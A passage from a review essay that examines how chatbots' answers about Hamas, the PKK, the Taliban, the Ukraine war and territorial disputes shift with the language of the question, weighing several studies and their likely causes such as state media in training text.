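Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 translate politically sensitive texts between Hebrew and English. They tracked terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria", the Israeli government's name for the West Bank. ChatGPT-4 tended to moderate the text in a left-leaning direction when translating into English and showed a right-leaning bias when translating into Hebrew. Claude and Gemini kept closer to the source.

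The direction of ChatGPT-4's shift depended on the language it was writing in, whereas a fixed political leaning would have shifted both translations the same way. This fits the idea that models tend to choose the noun that is usual in the output language, even when the source text supplies the right one. Two of the three models mostly avoided the shift, which is encouraging because it means that training one model on both languages doesn't make the shift unavoidable.

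The result is also relevant to the airstrike study. The most common word stems in that study, such as "kurd" and "civilian", are English, so it apparently counted words in GPT-3.5's own translations of its answers. If GPT-3.5 softened Hebrew labels when translating them into English, as ChatGPT-4 did, some Hebrew mentions of "terrorists" were counted as "militants", and the true gap with Arabic was more than sixfold. But GPT-3.5 is a different model, and nobody seems to have checked whether it softened the labels too.

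Many translation errors have nothing to do with politics, so an odd noun for an armed group in a translated answer may be an ordinary mistake. Al-Jarf (2025), in *AI Translation of the Gaza-Israel War Terminology*, ran 250 English and Arabic terms through Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. The two systems agreed on a correct equivalent for only 48% of them. Google Translate turned the weapon called a mortar into the mortar between bricks, and a military chief of staff into a head of workers. Al-Jarf entered most terms without a surrounding sentence, which makes such mistakes more likely, and she scored accuracy, not slant.

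### Chatbots as people meet them

Steinert and Kazenwadel queried GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, without web search. Chatbot apps may search the web, and their operators may take the user's location into account. Three audits have tested such apps, but two of them don't separate the effect of language from that of location.

*The Bias in the Machine*, a conference paper by Ram from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, compares three major chatbots' answers about the war between Israel and Hamas in Gaza. Ram asked in Hebrew from Israel, in English from the United Kingdom, and in Arabic from both Lebanon and Israel. The answers differed in how they presented facts, whom they held responsible and which sources they used. The public abstract doesn't quantify these differences or name the chatbots.

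If answers to Hebrew questions asked from Israel differ from answers to English questions asked from Britain, the cause could be the language, the country or both. The Arabic questions help separate these factors, because Hebrew and Arabic questions asked from Israel differ only in language, while Arabic questions asked from Israel and Lebanon differ only in place. If Ram's full results report these comparisons separately, they could show how much each factor contributes, which no other study of this war seems to have done.

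She also found that the chatbots relied heavily on official state institutions, even when these circulated contested or misleading claims. This probably affects how the chatbots label armed movements, because most official statements about a movement come from the states that fight it. An answer that paraphrases an army statement is likely to keep the army's term for the group.

Ynetnews' *Ask ChatGPT about Israel* reports a similar exercise by Whitebox, an Israeli company that tracks how brands and countries appear in chatbot answers. Whitebox asked ChatGPT the same questions about Israel's conduct in Gaza from Israel, the United States, Turkey and Spain. The answers from Israel emphasised self-defence and the fight against terrorism. Those from Spain focused on human rights and drew on sources such as Amnesty International and El País, while those from Turkey focused on the regional balance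 of power. Whitebox called the answers broadly similar and did not report how large the differences were. It concluded that influencing chatbot answers is increasingly important, a conclusion in which it has a commercial interest. Local sources may still explain some of the differences, since a chatbot that searches from Madrid will probably find Spanish newspapers.

ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026), the most detailed of the three audits, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in English and Persian between 9 and 30 March. Its questions were about antisemitism and the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran on 28 February, not about Hamas or the PKK. The researchers judged that every model named and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian than in English.

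Gemini nearly always acknowledged that Iran spreads antisemitism when asked in English, but rarely did when asked in Persian. In one Persian answer, it said only that the line between criticism of Israel and antisemitic tropes in official media "is sometimes blurred". Grok answered no in both languages when asked whether Donald Trump was a puppet for the Jews. In English it called the idea a conspiracy theory without credible evidence, but in Persian it denied only the "simple, conspiracy-driven sense" of the phrase and stressed Israeli influence over him. Switching languages came close to changing Gemini's verdict, but affected only the emphasis and confidence of Grok's.

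Other differences were factual. Some Persian answers discussed American involvement in a war with Iran as a future possibility when the war was already under way. ChatGPT supplied nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian, so it may not have searched the web for its Persian answers. The Persian answers were also inconsistent. Among those from Claude that ADL prints, one reports the start of the war, seven American dead and about 140 wounded, while another to the same question says there is officially no direct war. ADL asked each question ten times in each language but describes the results in words such as "rarely" and "nearly every", so it is unclear how often a Persian speaker would have received outdated information.

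The report's summary gives eight prompts and 800 answers, but eight prompts, each asked ten times of four models in two languages, would produce 640. Ten prompts would produce 800, and the appendix cites a "Prompt 10", so "eight" is probably the mistake. The appendix also uses "Prompt 7" for two different questions. The summary attributes a phrase about what American support "will most likely include" to Gemini, while the appendix lists it under Claude. Jewish Insider's *AI models more lax with antisemitism when engaging in Persian* (2026) repeated the attribution to Gemini. These inconsistencies weaken the comparison between companies more than the comparison between languages, because both models show the same pattern across languages.

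ADL is an advocacy group, and it acknowledges that it applied a Western framework for identifying antisemitism and wrote its questions with a conspiracy-minded user in mind. Gemini translated the Persian answers, including its own, and a native speaker checked a random sample of 20 plus the key answers discussed in the report. The report gives no rates and no independent coding, so its claim that every model did worse rests largely on ADL's reading. The printed examples are still persuasive, particularly those about the war, where readers can see that an answer is wrong without any framework.

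Those examples mention Hamas and Hezbollah only once, as "groups" that Ayatollah Khomeini wanted Iran to support. The word is neutral, so it doesn't show whether the label changes with the language. The problem with recent facts does carry over to armed movements. If a chatbot can miss a war in Persian while reporting it in English, it could as easily miss the PKK's dissolution in Kurdish.

### Nobody seems to have asked about the Taliban

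No published test appears to have compared how a chatbot describes the Taliban in Pashto, Dari and English, or to have asked one in those languages whether the Taliban are a terrorist organisation. The closest work uses one of these languages but covers a different subject.

*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested 13 models with the Political Compass Test in Pashto and four other languages of Pakistan. The test uses 62 statements to place people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. GPT models came out on the libertarian left in English and the authoritarian left in the Pakistani languages. The researchers also had models write headlines on 11 subjects, including blasphemy laws, press freedom and religious minorities.

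The study supports only the general point that switching to Pashto may change a model's political answers. None of its 11 subjects is an armed group, and a model that gives more authoritarian answers in Pashto won't necessarily describe the Taliban more favourably in Pashto. Many people favour strict blasphemy laws and still regard the Taliban as terrorists. The study also has only one answer per statement, model and language, 4,030 in total, so it can't distinguish a shift on any single statement from chance.

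Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025) contains answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small to 120 expert-written prompts about migration and asylum. Native speakers compared the English answers with those in Pashto, Persian, Arabic and Sorani, the Kurdish spoken in much of Iraq and Iran, and rated accuracy, safety, tone, refusals and other qualities. These ratings can show whether an Afghan asylum seeker gets a worse answer in Pashto than in English, but an answer could score well on all of them whether it called the Taliban a government, a regime or a terrorist group.

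ADL's Persian results give some reason to suspect that answers in Dari, the Afghan form of Persian, might be less detailed or less current. But ADL asked about Iran, and its reviewers were Iranian.

A proper test of how models describe the Taliban would need a longer list of nouns than one for Hamas or the PKK. The Taliban call their state the Islamic Emirate, and an answer may use that name or "de facto authorities", "regime" or "insurgents", though "insurgents" has been out of date since August 2021. English answers to "Are the Taliban a terrorist organisation?" might well be mixed, because the US State Department did not list the movement as one in late 2023. Researchers would therefore first have to reword the question within each language to see how much the answers vary without a change of language. With the airstrike study's 50 repeats, testing one wording in Pashto, Dari and English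 would take only 150 answers per model.

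## Do newer models change sides or only emphasis?

The language of a question can reverse a model's verdict on a conflict or only weaken it. A model's answer about who is right over the Aegean islands can favor Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish, which leaves two users with opposite beliefs. If its answers instead blame Russia for the war in Ukraine in both Ukrainian and Russian, but with more reservations in Russian, the users still agree about who is in the wrong and differ only about how clear-cut it is.

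Models released since GPT-3.5 change sides with the language of the question on some subjects and change only emphasis on others. They often change sides on some territorial disputes between states. On the war in Ukraine, the leading commercial models keep to one side overall, but how firmly they take it varies. Verdicts on Israel and the Palestinians change much less between languages than the gap in death tolls given by older models might suggest. There is very little evidence on how answers about Hamas, the PKK and the Taliban themselves change.

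### Having to name a side

The clearest reversals are in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*. Researchers at Qatar University put 24 political questions to nine models, the newest of which was GPT-5. Each model answered three wordings of every question, once each, and the wordings often ended with a list of permitted answers, such as "[Turkey, Greece]". A small model, Llama 3, then classified each answer by the side it took, and the researchers counted the majority of the three as the tested model's stance. People checked 60 of these classifications and found 58 correct.

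Eighteen of the questions concerned places where English is not the main language, and the researchers machine-translated these into the local languages. Two of the nine models tested, Llama 3 and Mistral-7B, could not answer the translated questions. That left seven: GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek.

In the seven disputes where each side had a different language, a model's stance reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases, which works out to 18 of 49 (seven models times seven disputes). For example, GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Turkey when asked in Turkish. The models tended to favour the side whose language the question was in.

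The reversals behind the 36.7% figure can't have been spread evenly over the disputes. The researchers don't break that figure down, but they give a related count. For every model and question, they counted how many of four changes to the prompt shifted the stance away from the one the model took on the plain English question. The four changes were translating the question, adding an argument for the opposite side, adding an argument for each side, and turning the question round. A model that takes opposite sides in two languages must depart from its English stance in at least one of them, so a count of zero rules out a reversal.

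In nine of the questions, speakers of different languages are on opposing sides, and the seven disputes are presumably among these nine. The table shows how many of the seven translated models changed their answer to each question at least once, for any of the four reasons.

| Question | Models that ever changed their answer (of 7) |
|---|---|
| Are the Palestinians oppressed? | 0 |
| Which side is justified in the Israel-Palestine conflict? | 1 |
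| Are the Palestinians entitled to their land? | 6 |
| Which side is justified in the Russia-Ukraine war? | 0 |
| Who owns Crimea? | 1 |
| Is "the Persian Gulf" the correct name? | 3 |
| Which side is justified over the Kuril islands (Japan and Russia)? | 4 |
| Which side is justified over the Aegean islands? | 5 |
| Which side is justified over Kashmir? | 7 |

In English, all nine models took the Palestinian side on all three questions about Israel and the Palestinians. None dropped the answer that Palestinians are oppressed when the language changed or a counterargument was added. Of the seven models tested in translation, only o3-mini changed its verdict on which side is justified, and it had already given the opposite answer to one of the three English wordings. The counts don't show whether the change came from the Arabic, the Hebrew or one of the added arguments.

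Much of the change on the land question, which seems to be an exception, is probably an artefact of how the question was reversed. The researchers replaced "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with "Are the Israelis entitled to their land?" and counted a yes to both as a change of sides, but plenty of people would say yes to both without contradicting themselves. Mistral and Llama 3 also changed their answers to this question, and since they had no translated answers, language can't have been the reason. GPT-4o was the only one of the nine models that never changed on land, and one of only two whose answers on every issue stayed consistent when the question was reversed.

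The other model was DeepSeek, and its stance did change with the language. DeepSeek's stance changed on seven of the translated questions, including the one about land, and translation changed it on all seven. So DeepSeek answered in English that the Palestinians are entitled to their land and took the opposite view in at least one of the two local languages. Hebrew is the obvious guess, though the totals can't confirm it.

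At most 7 of the 18 reversals can therefore concern Israel and the Palestinians, and the real number is probably much lower. GPT-3.5, by contrast, gave death tolls for Israeli airstrikes that differed by a third between Hebrew and Arabic. The two results come from different models, so they don't conflict, but they suggest that a verdict can stay the same across languages even when numbers or wording change. None of the three questions mentions Hamas, so a model could answer in every language that Palestinians are oppressed and still call Hamas terrorist only in Hebrew.

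Newer models were not always steadier across languages. GPT-4o and GPT-5 agreed with each other on all 24 questions in English, but translation changed six of GPT-4o's stances and three of GPT-5's. It changed four for GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller and older than GPT-5, and one for Grok-3-mini. Each model answered each wording only once, so differences this small are weak evidence that one model is steadier than another.

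### What a forced choice hides

A test that records only which side a model picks is a poor measure of how much its answers shift between languages. Suppose a model sides with the Palestinians in 95% of its Arabic answers and 65% of its Hebrew ones. If researchers collect three answers per language and take the majority, they would record the same stance in both languages about seven times in ten, despite the 30-point shift. If a model picks India over Kashmir in 55% of its Hindi answers and 45% of its Urdu ones, the shift is only 10 points, but they would record opposite stances about half the time.

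Kashmir is probably a case of this second kind. Even in English, eight of the nine models gave conflicting answers to the three wordings of the Kashmir question, so they had no firm position to change. The Aegean case is harder to explain this way. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek both chose Greece in all three English wordings, but translating the question still changed their stance. Three matching answers are weak evidence of a firm position. Either way, a user who asks about the Aegean in Turkish sees only the model's answer, not how likely the model was to give it.

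The Palestinian answers stayed on the same side in Hebrew and in Arabic, but they may have been more emphatic in one language than in the other. Testing for that requires a scale that measures how strongly each answer takes a side.

### Twenty statements in 112 languages

Chupilkin's September 2026 test of GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on the war in Ukraine is the largest test of the language effect on current models. It used ten pairs of statements on topics such as the motives for the invasion, sanctions and the terms of peace. The pair on Crimea, for example, has one statement that Russia's historical ties give it a legitimate claim to the peninsula and another that Ukraine has a legitimate claim because of its internationally recognised borders. The test covered 112 languages and produced 67,200 scores.

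The balance score for a language is a simple difference:

$$B = \bar{R} - \bar{U}$$

$\bar{R}$ is the average agreement with the ten pro-Russian statements and $\bar{U}$ is the average agreement with the ten pro-Ukrainian ones, both on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that agreed fully with every pro-Ukrainian statement and rejected every pro-Russian one would score −100, and one that agreed equally with both sets would score 0.

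Averaged over the three models, the balance was −70.49 in Ukrainian and −44.97 in Russian. The gap of 25.52 points is more than a third of the distance from the Ukrainian score to neutrality. The average leaned towards Ukraine in all 112 languages, though by different amounts. The score closest to zero was −27.31, in Sango, the national language of the Central African Republic.

These three models' answers about the war are close to the world average when the question is in Russian and unusually pro-Ukrainian when it is in Ukrainian. Chupilkin also gave each country the average score of its official languages, and the mean over 197 countries and territories was −47.92, with a standard deviation of 4.72. Russian, at −44.97, is close to that mean, and Mandarin, at −42.72, leans slightly further towards Russia. Ukrainian is nearly five standard deviations from the mean in the other direction,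 where even Swedish reaches only −53.87.

The differences among the other languages correlate with public opinion and foreign aid. Countries whose languages score closer to Russia tend to have more favourable views of Russia in opinion polls (a correlation of 0.57), and the donors among them tend to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71). Chupilkin suggests, but does not claim to have shown, that information warfare has reached the models' training text.

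A balance score is an average difference, so different changes in a model's answers can produce the same score. A drop from −70 to −45 could mean that agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements fell from 90 to 65 while agreement with the pro-Russian ones stayed at 20, or that the first stayed at 90 while the second rose from 20 to 45. In the first case, the Russian-speaking user gets weaker support for the Ukrainian position, and in the second, substantial support for Russian claims. The published averages don't show which happened. A model that understood a language badly and answered 50 to everything would also score near zero, which may partly explain the result for Sango.

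The result also doesn't exclude reversals on single statements. Many Western academics accept the claim that NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the war, and a model could accept it in one language and reject it in another without changing which side its average over ten topics falls on. Dropping any one pair of statements hardly changes how the countries rank, so no single topic produces the pattern, but this check doesn't show whether the verdict on any single statement flips.

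The forced-choice results agree with Chupilkin's on the main point. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, none of the seven models tested in translation changed its verdict on the war itself, and only DeepSeek changed its verdict on Crimea. By the same calculation as for land, translation caused that change too.

Smaller models may be less steady. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download, and three variants that other developers had trained further for Ukrainian or Russian users. In English, Ukrainian and Russian, each model divided 100% between two rival positions on ten contested narratives, so a weakening appears as a smaller share and a reversal as a share that crosses 50%. When asked in Russian, the original Gemma gave only 35% to the position that Ukrainians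 are a distinct nation, which puts it on the Kremlin's side of that question.

After the further training, the variant meant for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least when the question was in Russian, and the variant meant for Russian users rejected it most strongly. A model built for one side of a conflict may therefore not support that side when questioned in the other side's language.

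The war in Ukraine is between two internationally recognised states, although Russian state media persistently deny that Ukraine is one. The scores show how large a language effect can be in current models and what form it takes, but not how the same models treat armed movements such as Hamas or the PKK.

### When the model writes at length

Few people ask a chatbot to rate its agreement with a statement. Most ask for an explanation, which can favor one side without stating a verdict.

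Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 a document by Ukrainian civil society groups and asked for a political analysis, once in Russian and once in Ukrainian, with prompts meant to be equivalent. The Russian analysis cast the signatories as an illegitimate elite undermining a democratic mandate, while the Ukrainian one treated them as legitimate participants in a democratic argument. The model changed sides on whether a group has any right to do what it is doing, a question that also matters for armed movements. But the test covered only one model and one document, whose signatories were unarmed, so it shows that a recent model can change sides but doesn't establish how often this happens.

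It also seems at odds with Chupilkin's finding that the leading models keep to one side. The difference in subject may explain this. Most governments have condemned the invasion of Ukraine, and the models presumably learned that condemnation in many languages, whereas a quarrel inside Ukrainian politics has no such settled answer. If so, Hamas and the PKK may be closer to Smirnov's case than to Chupilkin's, since governments are divided over Hamas and the press is divided over what to call either group. This is a guess, though, and one document is weak evidence.

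Changing the language can also change an answer's tone without changing its position. In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) had six models play out an invented maritime crisis modelled on the dispute between Greece and Turkey, in ten games in English and ten in Turkish. GPT-4o scored every public statement from 0 to 1 for how coercive it was and how much it conceded. In Turkish, Llama-4's statements became more coercive (from 0.65 to 0.77), while Gemini 3.1 Pro's became much less coercive (from 0.48 to 0.19). DeepSeek-R1's also became less coercive, but by a smaller amount. GPT-4o's own statements showed no detectable change. No model's concession scores changed significantly after correction for multiple testing.

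Ten games per language can reveal only large effects, so the experiment may have missed smaller changes in position. A worse problem is that each model played the same country in every game, with Llama-4 standing in for Greece and Gemini for the United States. Turkish may have made Llama-4 harsher in general, or it may have made any model playing Greece harsher, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The result is still some evidence against the idea that Turkish pushes every model in the same direction.

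Chatbots sometimes refuse to answer in one language but take a side in another. Euronews (2026) describes an audit by the research group Policy Genome, which put seven questions about Russian disinformation to six chatbots. Alice, the Russian company Yandex's chatbot, refused to answer in English, so testing it only in English would have revealed no bias. In Ukrainian it mostly refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers, and in Russian it mostly followed the Kremlin's line.

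A milder failure is to present a settled fact as a matter of opinion. According to the European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, chatbots did this with clear facts about the war in Ukraine in 5% to 19% of cases. An answer that treats whether the Bucha massacre was staged as open to debate lends credibility to a false claim without endorsing it. Most of the softer Persian answers that ADL collected about antisemitism and the war with Iran are of this type.

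### How much of this carries over to the movements

The only direct test of a verdict on an armed movement is the Turkish study that asked five chatbots whether the PKK is a terrorist organisation. The typical answer was "yes" in Turkish and "controversial" in the other four languages. "Controversial" is a weaker or withheld verdict rather than a reversal, because "no" was also an option and was not the typical answer in any language.

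But that depends heavily on which answers were allowed. The study allowed "controversial", whereas the Aegean question allowed only Greece or Turkey. If the study had required a yes or no, some of those "controversial" answers would have become "no", and the same models might have been recorded as changing sides. If the Aegean question had let models answer that both countries have a case, some of the reversals there might have been abstentions. Comparing the two studies directly would make models look steadier on the PKK than on the Aegean islands, when the difference may come from the allowed answers.

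No published test of this kind compares verdicts on Hamas or the Taliban across the relevant languages. The closest evidence for Hamas is the stable answers about Palestinian oppression, but these are only loosely related to verdicts on Hamas itself. Mansour Abbas, the Israeli Arab politician who calls Hamas a terror organisation, could consistently believe that Palestinians are oppressed, and a model could likewise give both answers.

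Chupilkin's method would suit the question well. Its 112 languages include Arabic, Hebrew, Turkish, Persian, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish, though not Kurmanji, which most Kurds in Turkey speak. One pair of statements might be "Hamas is primarily a terrorist organisation" and "Hamas is primarily a resistance movement", with similar pairs for the PKK and the Taliban. Researchers should publish agreement with each statement separately, because a model whose answers agree with both statements in Arabic and neither in Hebrew would have a balance of zero in both languages. Testing twenty statements in those six languages, with ten repetitions on three models, would require 3,600 answers, about a twentieth of what Chupilkin collected on Ukraine.

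## Why does the language change the answer?

Most researchers who measured these differences did not look for their cause. Steinert and Kazenwadel did, by comparing GPT-3.5's death tolls with what newspapers printed in the days after each strike. Others have since examined training text, conflicting documents and the language in which a model reasons, though rarely with questions about Hamas, the PKK or the Taliban. No single cause explains all the differences, and the one that best explains why an answer denies an airstrike does little to explain why an answer contains the word "terrorist".

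### Strikes that the Turkish press barely covered

The simplest explanation is that people publish different things in different languages. Steinert and Kazenwadel looked for reports in Turkish on 50 Turkish airstrikes. They searched LexisNexis, a commercial news archive, for articles published on the day of each strike or in the next three days that contained the Turkish word for "airstrike" and the place that was hit. Leaving out running totals that covered several attacks, they found a report that gave a death toll for only one of the strikes, the one on Sinjar.

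This fits the evasive answers well. The international press had covered all 50 strikes, so GPT-3.5's training data probably included English reports of some of them. But a model that answers in Turkish relies most heavily on Turkish text, and if that text hardly mentions the people killed in these strikes, the model has little information about them to use. It then brings up the story of the 13 captives in the cave instead, where the victims were Turkish.

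The comparison lacks Hebrew and Kurdish articles, though, because LexisNexis has none and the researchers found no other archive that does. We therefore don't know whether Kurdish media reported the strikes more fully than Turkish media, or whether Hebrew newspapers reported lower tolls than Arabic ones. The search may also have missed Turkish reports that used the word "operation" instead of "airstrike". LexisNexis contains professional news, while GPT-3.5 was also trained on social media and other unedited text.

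### When the model mixes up two strikes

When asked in Arabic, GPT-3.5 gave significantly higher death tolls for these strikes than Arabic newspapers did, which suggests that it was not simply repeating a slanted press. The newspapers' figures agreed with the UCDP's, which rest largely on international reporting, so there was no sign that the Arabic press had inflated the tolls.

Steinert and Kazenwadel attribute the excess to two known weaknesses of language models. Models are bad at recalling long-tail knowledge, meaning facts that appear rarely in the training text. They also show co-occurrence bias, a tendency to answer with whatever often appears near the words of the question, whether or not it is correct. The strike on Nuseirat on 21 August 2014 is a long-tail fact because it was one of many in a summer of heavy bombing. But "Israeli airstrike", "refugee camp" and "killed" appear together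 in many texts about other strikes, and in running totals for whole wars. A model that has not reliably learned the details of the Nuseirat strike may take its number from one of those.

When a model borrows a death toll from another strike, the number will usually be too high, because strikes that kill many people get more coverage. The number will also depend on the language, because a strike that is widely covered in Arabic may get little coverage in Hebrew.

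An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose one strike on a refugee camp killed 3 people, another strike on the same camp killed 20, and every newspaper reported both tolls correctly. If the model gives the larger toll for the smaller strike in half of its Arabic answers, its Arabic average for that strike is 11.5. If it does so in only 30% of its Hebrew answers, because Hebrew texts mention the deadlier strike less often, its Hebrew average is 8.1. By the airstrike study's formula, that is a gap of 35%, about the size of the real one, and both averages are far above the true toll of 3.

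The explanation is plausible, but nobody has traced where GPT-3.5's numbers came from. The agreement between the Arabic press and the UCDP is weaker evidence than it looks, since international reporters may have taken their figures from the same local officials as the Arabic newspapers. The comparison also didn't include Hebrew newspapers, so a slant in the Hebrew press could account for part of the gap.

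A better check would be to use the published logs to compare the model's figures with the UCDP's strike by strike. If the model was reusing numbers from other strikes, the two sets of figures should be only weakly correlated. If it had information about the strikes but exaggerated the numbers, its figures should be higher than the UCDP's but rise and fall with them.

Steinert and Kazenwadel also compared GPT-3.5's Arabic answers about five of the Israeli strikes with Arabic news reports, using four standard sentiment measures, which score a text by its positive and negative words. The answers were consistently more negative than the reports. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from social media and blogs, which may be more one-sided. Another possible explanation is that an answer to "What happened in the airstrike?" is almost all about the dead and injured, while a news report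 may also cover ceasefire talks and official statements. The comparison covered only five strikes and scored the texts in English translation, so it isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

### State media in the training text

It is plausible that slanted training text produces slanted answers, but this is hard to test because the companies do not publish their training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing it, with six linked studies that mostly concern China.

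Researchers collected text that they knew the Chinese state had written or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying the thought of Xi Jinping. They looked for long runs of the same words in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models. About 3.1 million pages matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese pages and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

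The researchers tested whether commercial models had learned from such text by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the rest of the Chinese web.

The most informative study is an experiment on Llama 2, a small open model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text. The researchers trained versions of it further, each on one of three sets of documents: scripted articles, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese "Is China an autocracy?",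 the original model answered that it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it was not and called China a democratic country.

The commercial models behaved as this would predict. Nine human assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese and English versions of the same questions about China, without knowing which was which. They picked the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects. When a language model judged the answers instead, it picked the Chinese version 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o.

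The last study looked beyond China, at 37 countries, including Israel and Turkey, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about its government tended to be in its own language, compared with English. Waight and colleagues report replicating this result, the Chinese-English comparison and the finding about memorised phrases on the newest models available at publication.

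They suspect that this influence is strongest where an institution publishes a lot, uses set phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training text and mostly spoken in one country. The Turkish state's vocabulary fits this description fairly well. In the Turkish study of five chatbots, the typical answer in Turkish was that FETÖ, the Gülen movement, is a terrorist organisation. Neither the United States nor the European Union lists it as one, so Turkish official text is a likely source of that answer.

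The Chinese questions also produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea from several models, so the effect can extend to a government's friends. If the training text reflects the Turkish government's view of Hamas as a liberation group, Turkish answers should be harsher than English ones about the PKK and milder about Hamas. Nobody appears to have tested this. It would be a useful test because a model that is merely blunter in Turkish would be harsher about both groups.

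Answers in the other languages are harder to predict. Many governments use Arabic, and they disagree about Hamas. No national government works mainly in Kurdish. The Taliban govern Afghanistan, where Pashto and Dari are the main languages, so their own terms may now enter the training text in those languages, as the terms used by state media do elsewhere.

The experiment with Llama 2 also showed that the scripted articles had the largest effect in Chinese and spilled over most into languages with similar writing, such as Japanese. This may explain why GPT-3.5, in the airstrike study, used "terrorist" far more often in Hebrew than in Arabic but almost equally often in Turkish and Kurdish. Hebrew and Arabic have different scripts, while Turkish and Kurmanji are both usually written in Latin letters, so a model trained on little Kurdish text may have carried Turkish wording over into Kurdish.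 This is a guess, and the large difference between Turkish and Kurdish in mentions of killed children is evidence against it.

All this is good evidence that state media can shift a model's answers, but it is much less certain how much of the shift in any commercial model comes from state media. In the experiment, Llama 2 was trained on a concentrated set of scripted articles after its original training on general text, whereas such articles are a small part of a commercial model's huge training data. The comparison of 37 countries shows only a correlation. The studies that rated models' answers measured only how favourable the answers were to governments and their leaders, and none included questions about an armed movement.

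### What ordinary speakers write

Ordinary Chinese web pages also made Llama 2 more favourable to the government, though less than the scripted articles did. A language effect can therefore arise without state propaganda. It may be enough that people who write in one language mostly hold a different opinion from people who write in another.

Catalonia resembles the Turkish-Kurdish case in having a state's main language and a regional one. According to Notes from Poland (2025), *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?* by Walker and Timoneda found that GPT-3.5 produced texts critical of Catalan independence twice as often in Spanish as in Catalan. It was also 23% more likely to give liberal answers about abortion in Swedish than in Polish, with English in between. Walker and Timoneda attribute the differences to the norms and beliefs of the people who wrote the training text. That is the natural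 explanation, but it rests on the match between the answers and local opinion, and the answers were not traced to particular texts.

Chupilkin's scores for the models' answers also correlate with how 183 countries voted on six United Nations resolutions about the war in Ukraine. Countries whose languages produced answers closer to Russia's side tended to support the resolutions less. This correlation is 0.38, weaker than those with public opinion of Russia and aid to Ukraine. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is about 15% for the votes, 32% for opinion and 50% for aid.

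Chupilkin suspects propaganda, but his study does not trace any narrative through the training text. The correlations would look much the same if the models had only learned what Poles or Algerians sincerely think. They could also reflect how well the models know each language. Models may score closer to neutral in languages they know badly, and the governments that give Ukraine the most aid are mainly those of rich European countries, whose languages tend to be well represented online.

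For Hamas and the PKK, the difference between propaganda and sincere opinion matters to anyone who wants to correct the models' answers. Developers could conceivably remove scripted articles from the training text, but if they removed what most Hebrew or Kurdish speakers believe about the conflict, little text on the subject would remain in either language.

### When two documents disagree

A chatbot that searches the web can find information missing from its training data, but it then has to deal with sources that contradict each other. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) gave 12 models collections of up to 34 news articles containing two planted sentences that contradicted each other, usually in different languages. One sentence might name John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band, and the other John Ashwren. The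 researchers asked each model who the singer was, then swapped the languages of the two sentences and asked again. If the answer changed with the swap, the model had chosen between the sentences based on their language.

The models almost never mentioned the contradiction. GPT-5.2 gave both names in none of its 2,400 answers about short collections and in 13 of its 2,400 answers about long ones. The question asked for "only the full name", which discourages a longer reply. In a smaller test without that instruction, the models pointed out more contradictions but still missed most of them.

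When language determined the choice, several models tended to choose the sentence in the language of the question. GPT-5-nano, for instance, chose the Russian sentence over others almost only when the question was in Russian. Most models also underused Russian sources, whatever the language of the question.

Östling and Kurfalı write that factors other than language decided at least 90% of cases, but this looks like a mistake. They compare the largest count for any two languages, 97 for English and Russian in GPT-5-mini, with a maximum of 1,200. In the design they describe, 1,200 is the total for all ten language pairs, and each pair has only 120 comparisons. Language would then have decided about 81% of GPT-5-mini's comparisons between English and Russian. Across all ten pairs, it decided at least 259 of that model's 1,200 comparisons, or more than a fifth. Language had much less effect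 on other models, so it usually wasn't the deciding factor, but its influence could be far larger than the paper's figure suggests.

For example, a chatbot asked how many people died in the Sinjar airstrike might find the Turkish report of one death and an international report of five. If it behaved as in this experiment, it would give only one of these figures, and it would be more likely to give the Turkish figure if the question were in Turkish.

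The test's five languages included Turkish but not Arabic, Hebrew or Kurdish. The planted facts concerned invented singers and executives, so there was no political reason to favor either version. The researchers also set the models to reason as little as possible, and more reasoning might reveal more contradictions. Each model received both documents, but in real use a search in Turkish may never return the international report, leaving the model to answer without it.

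### The language of the reasoning

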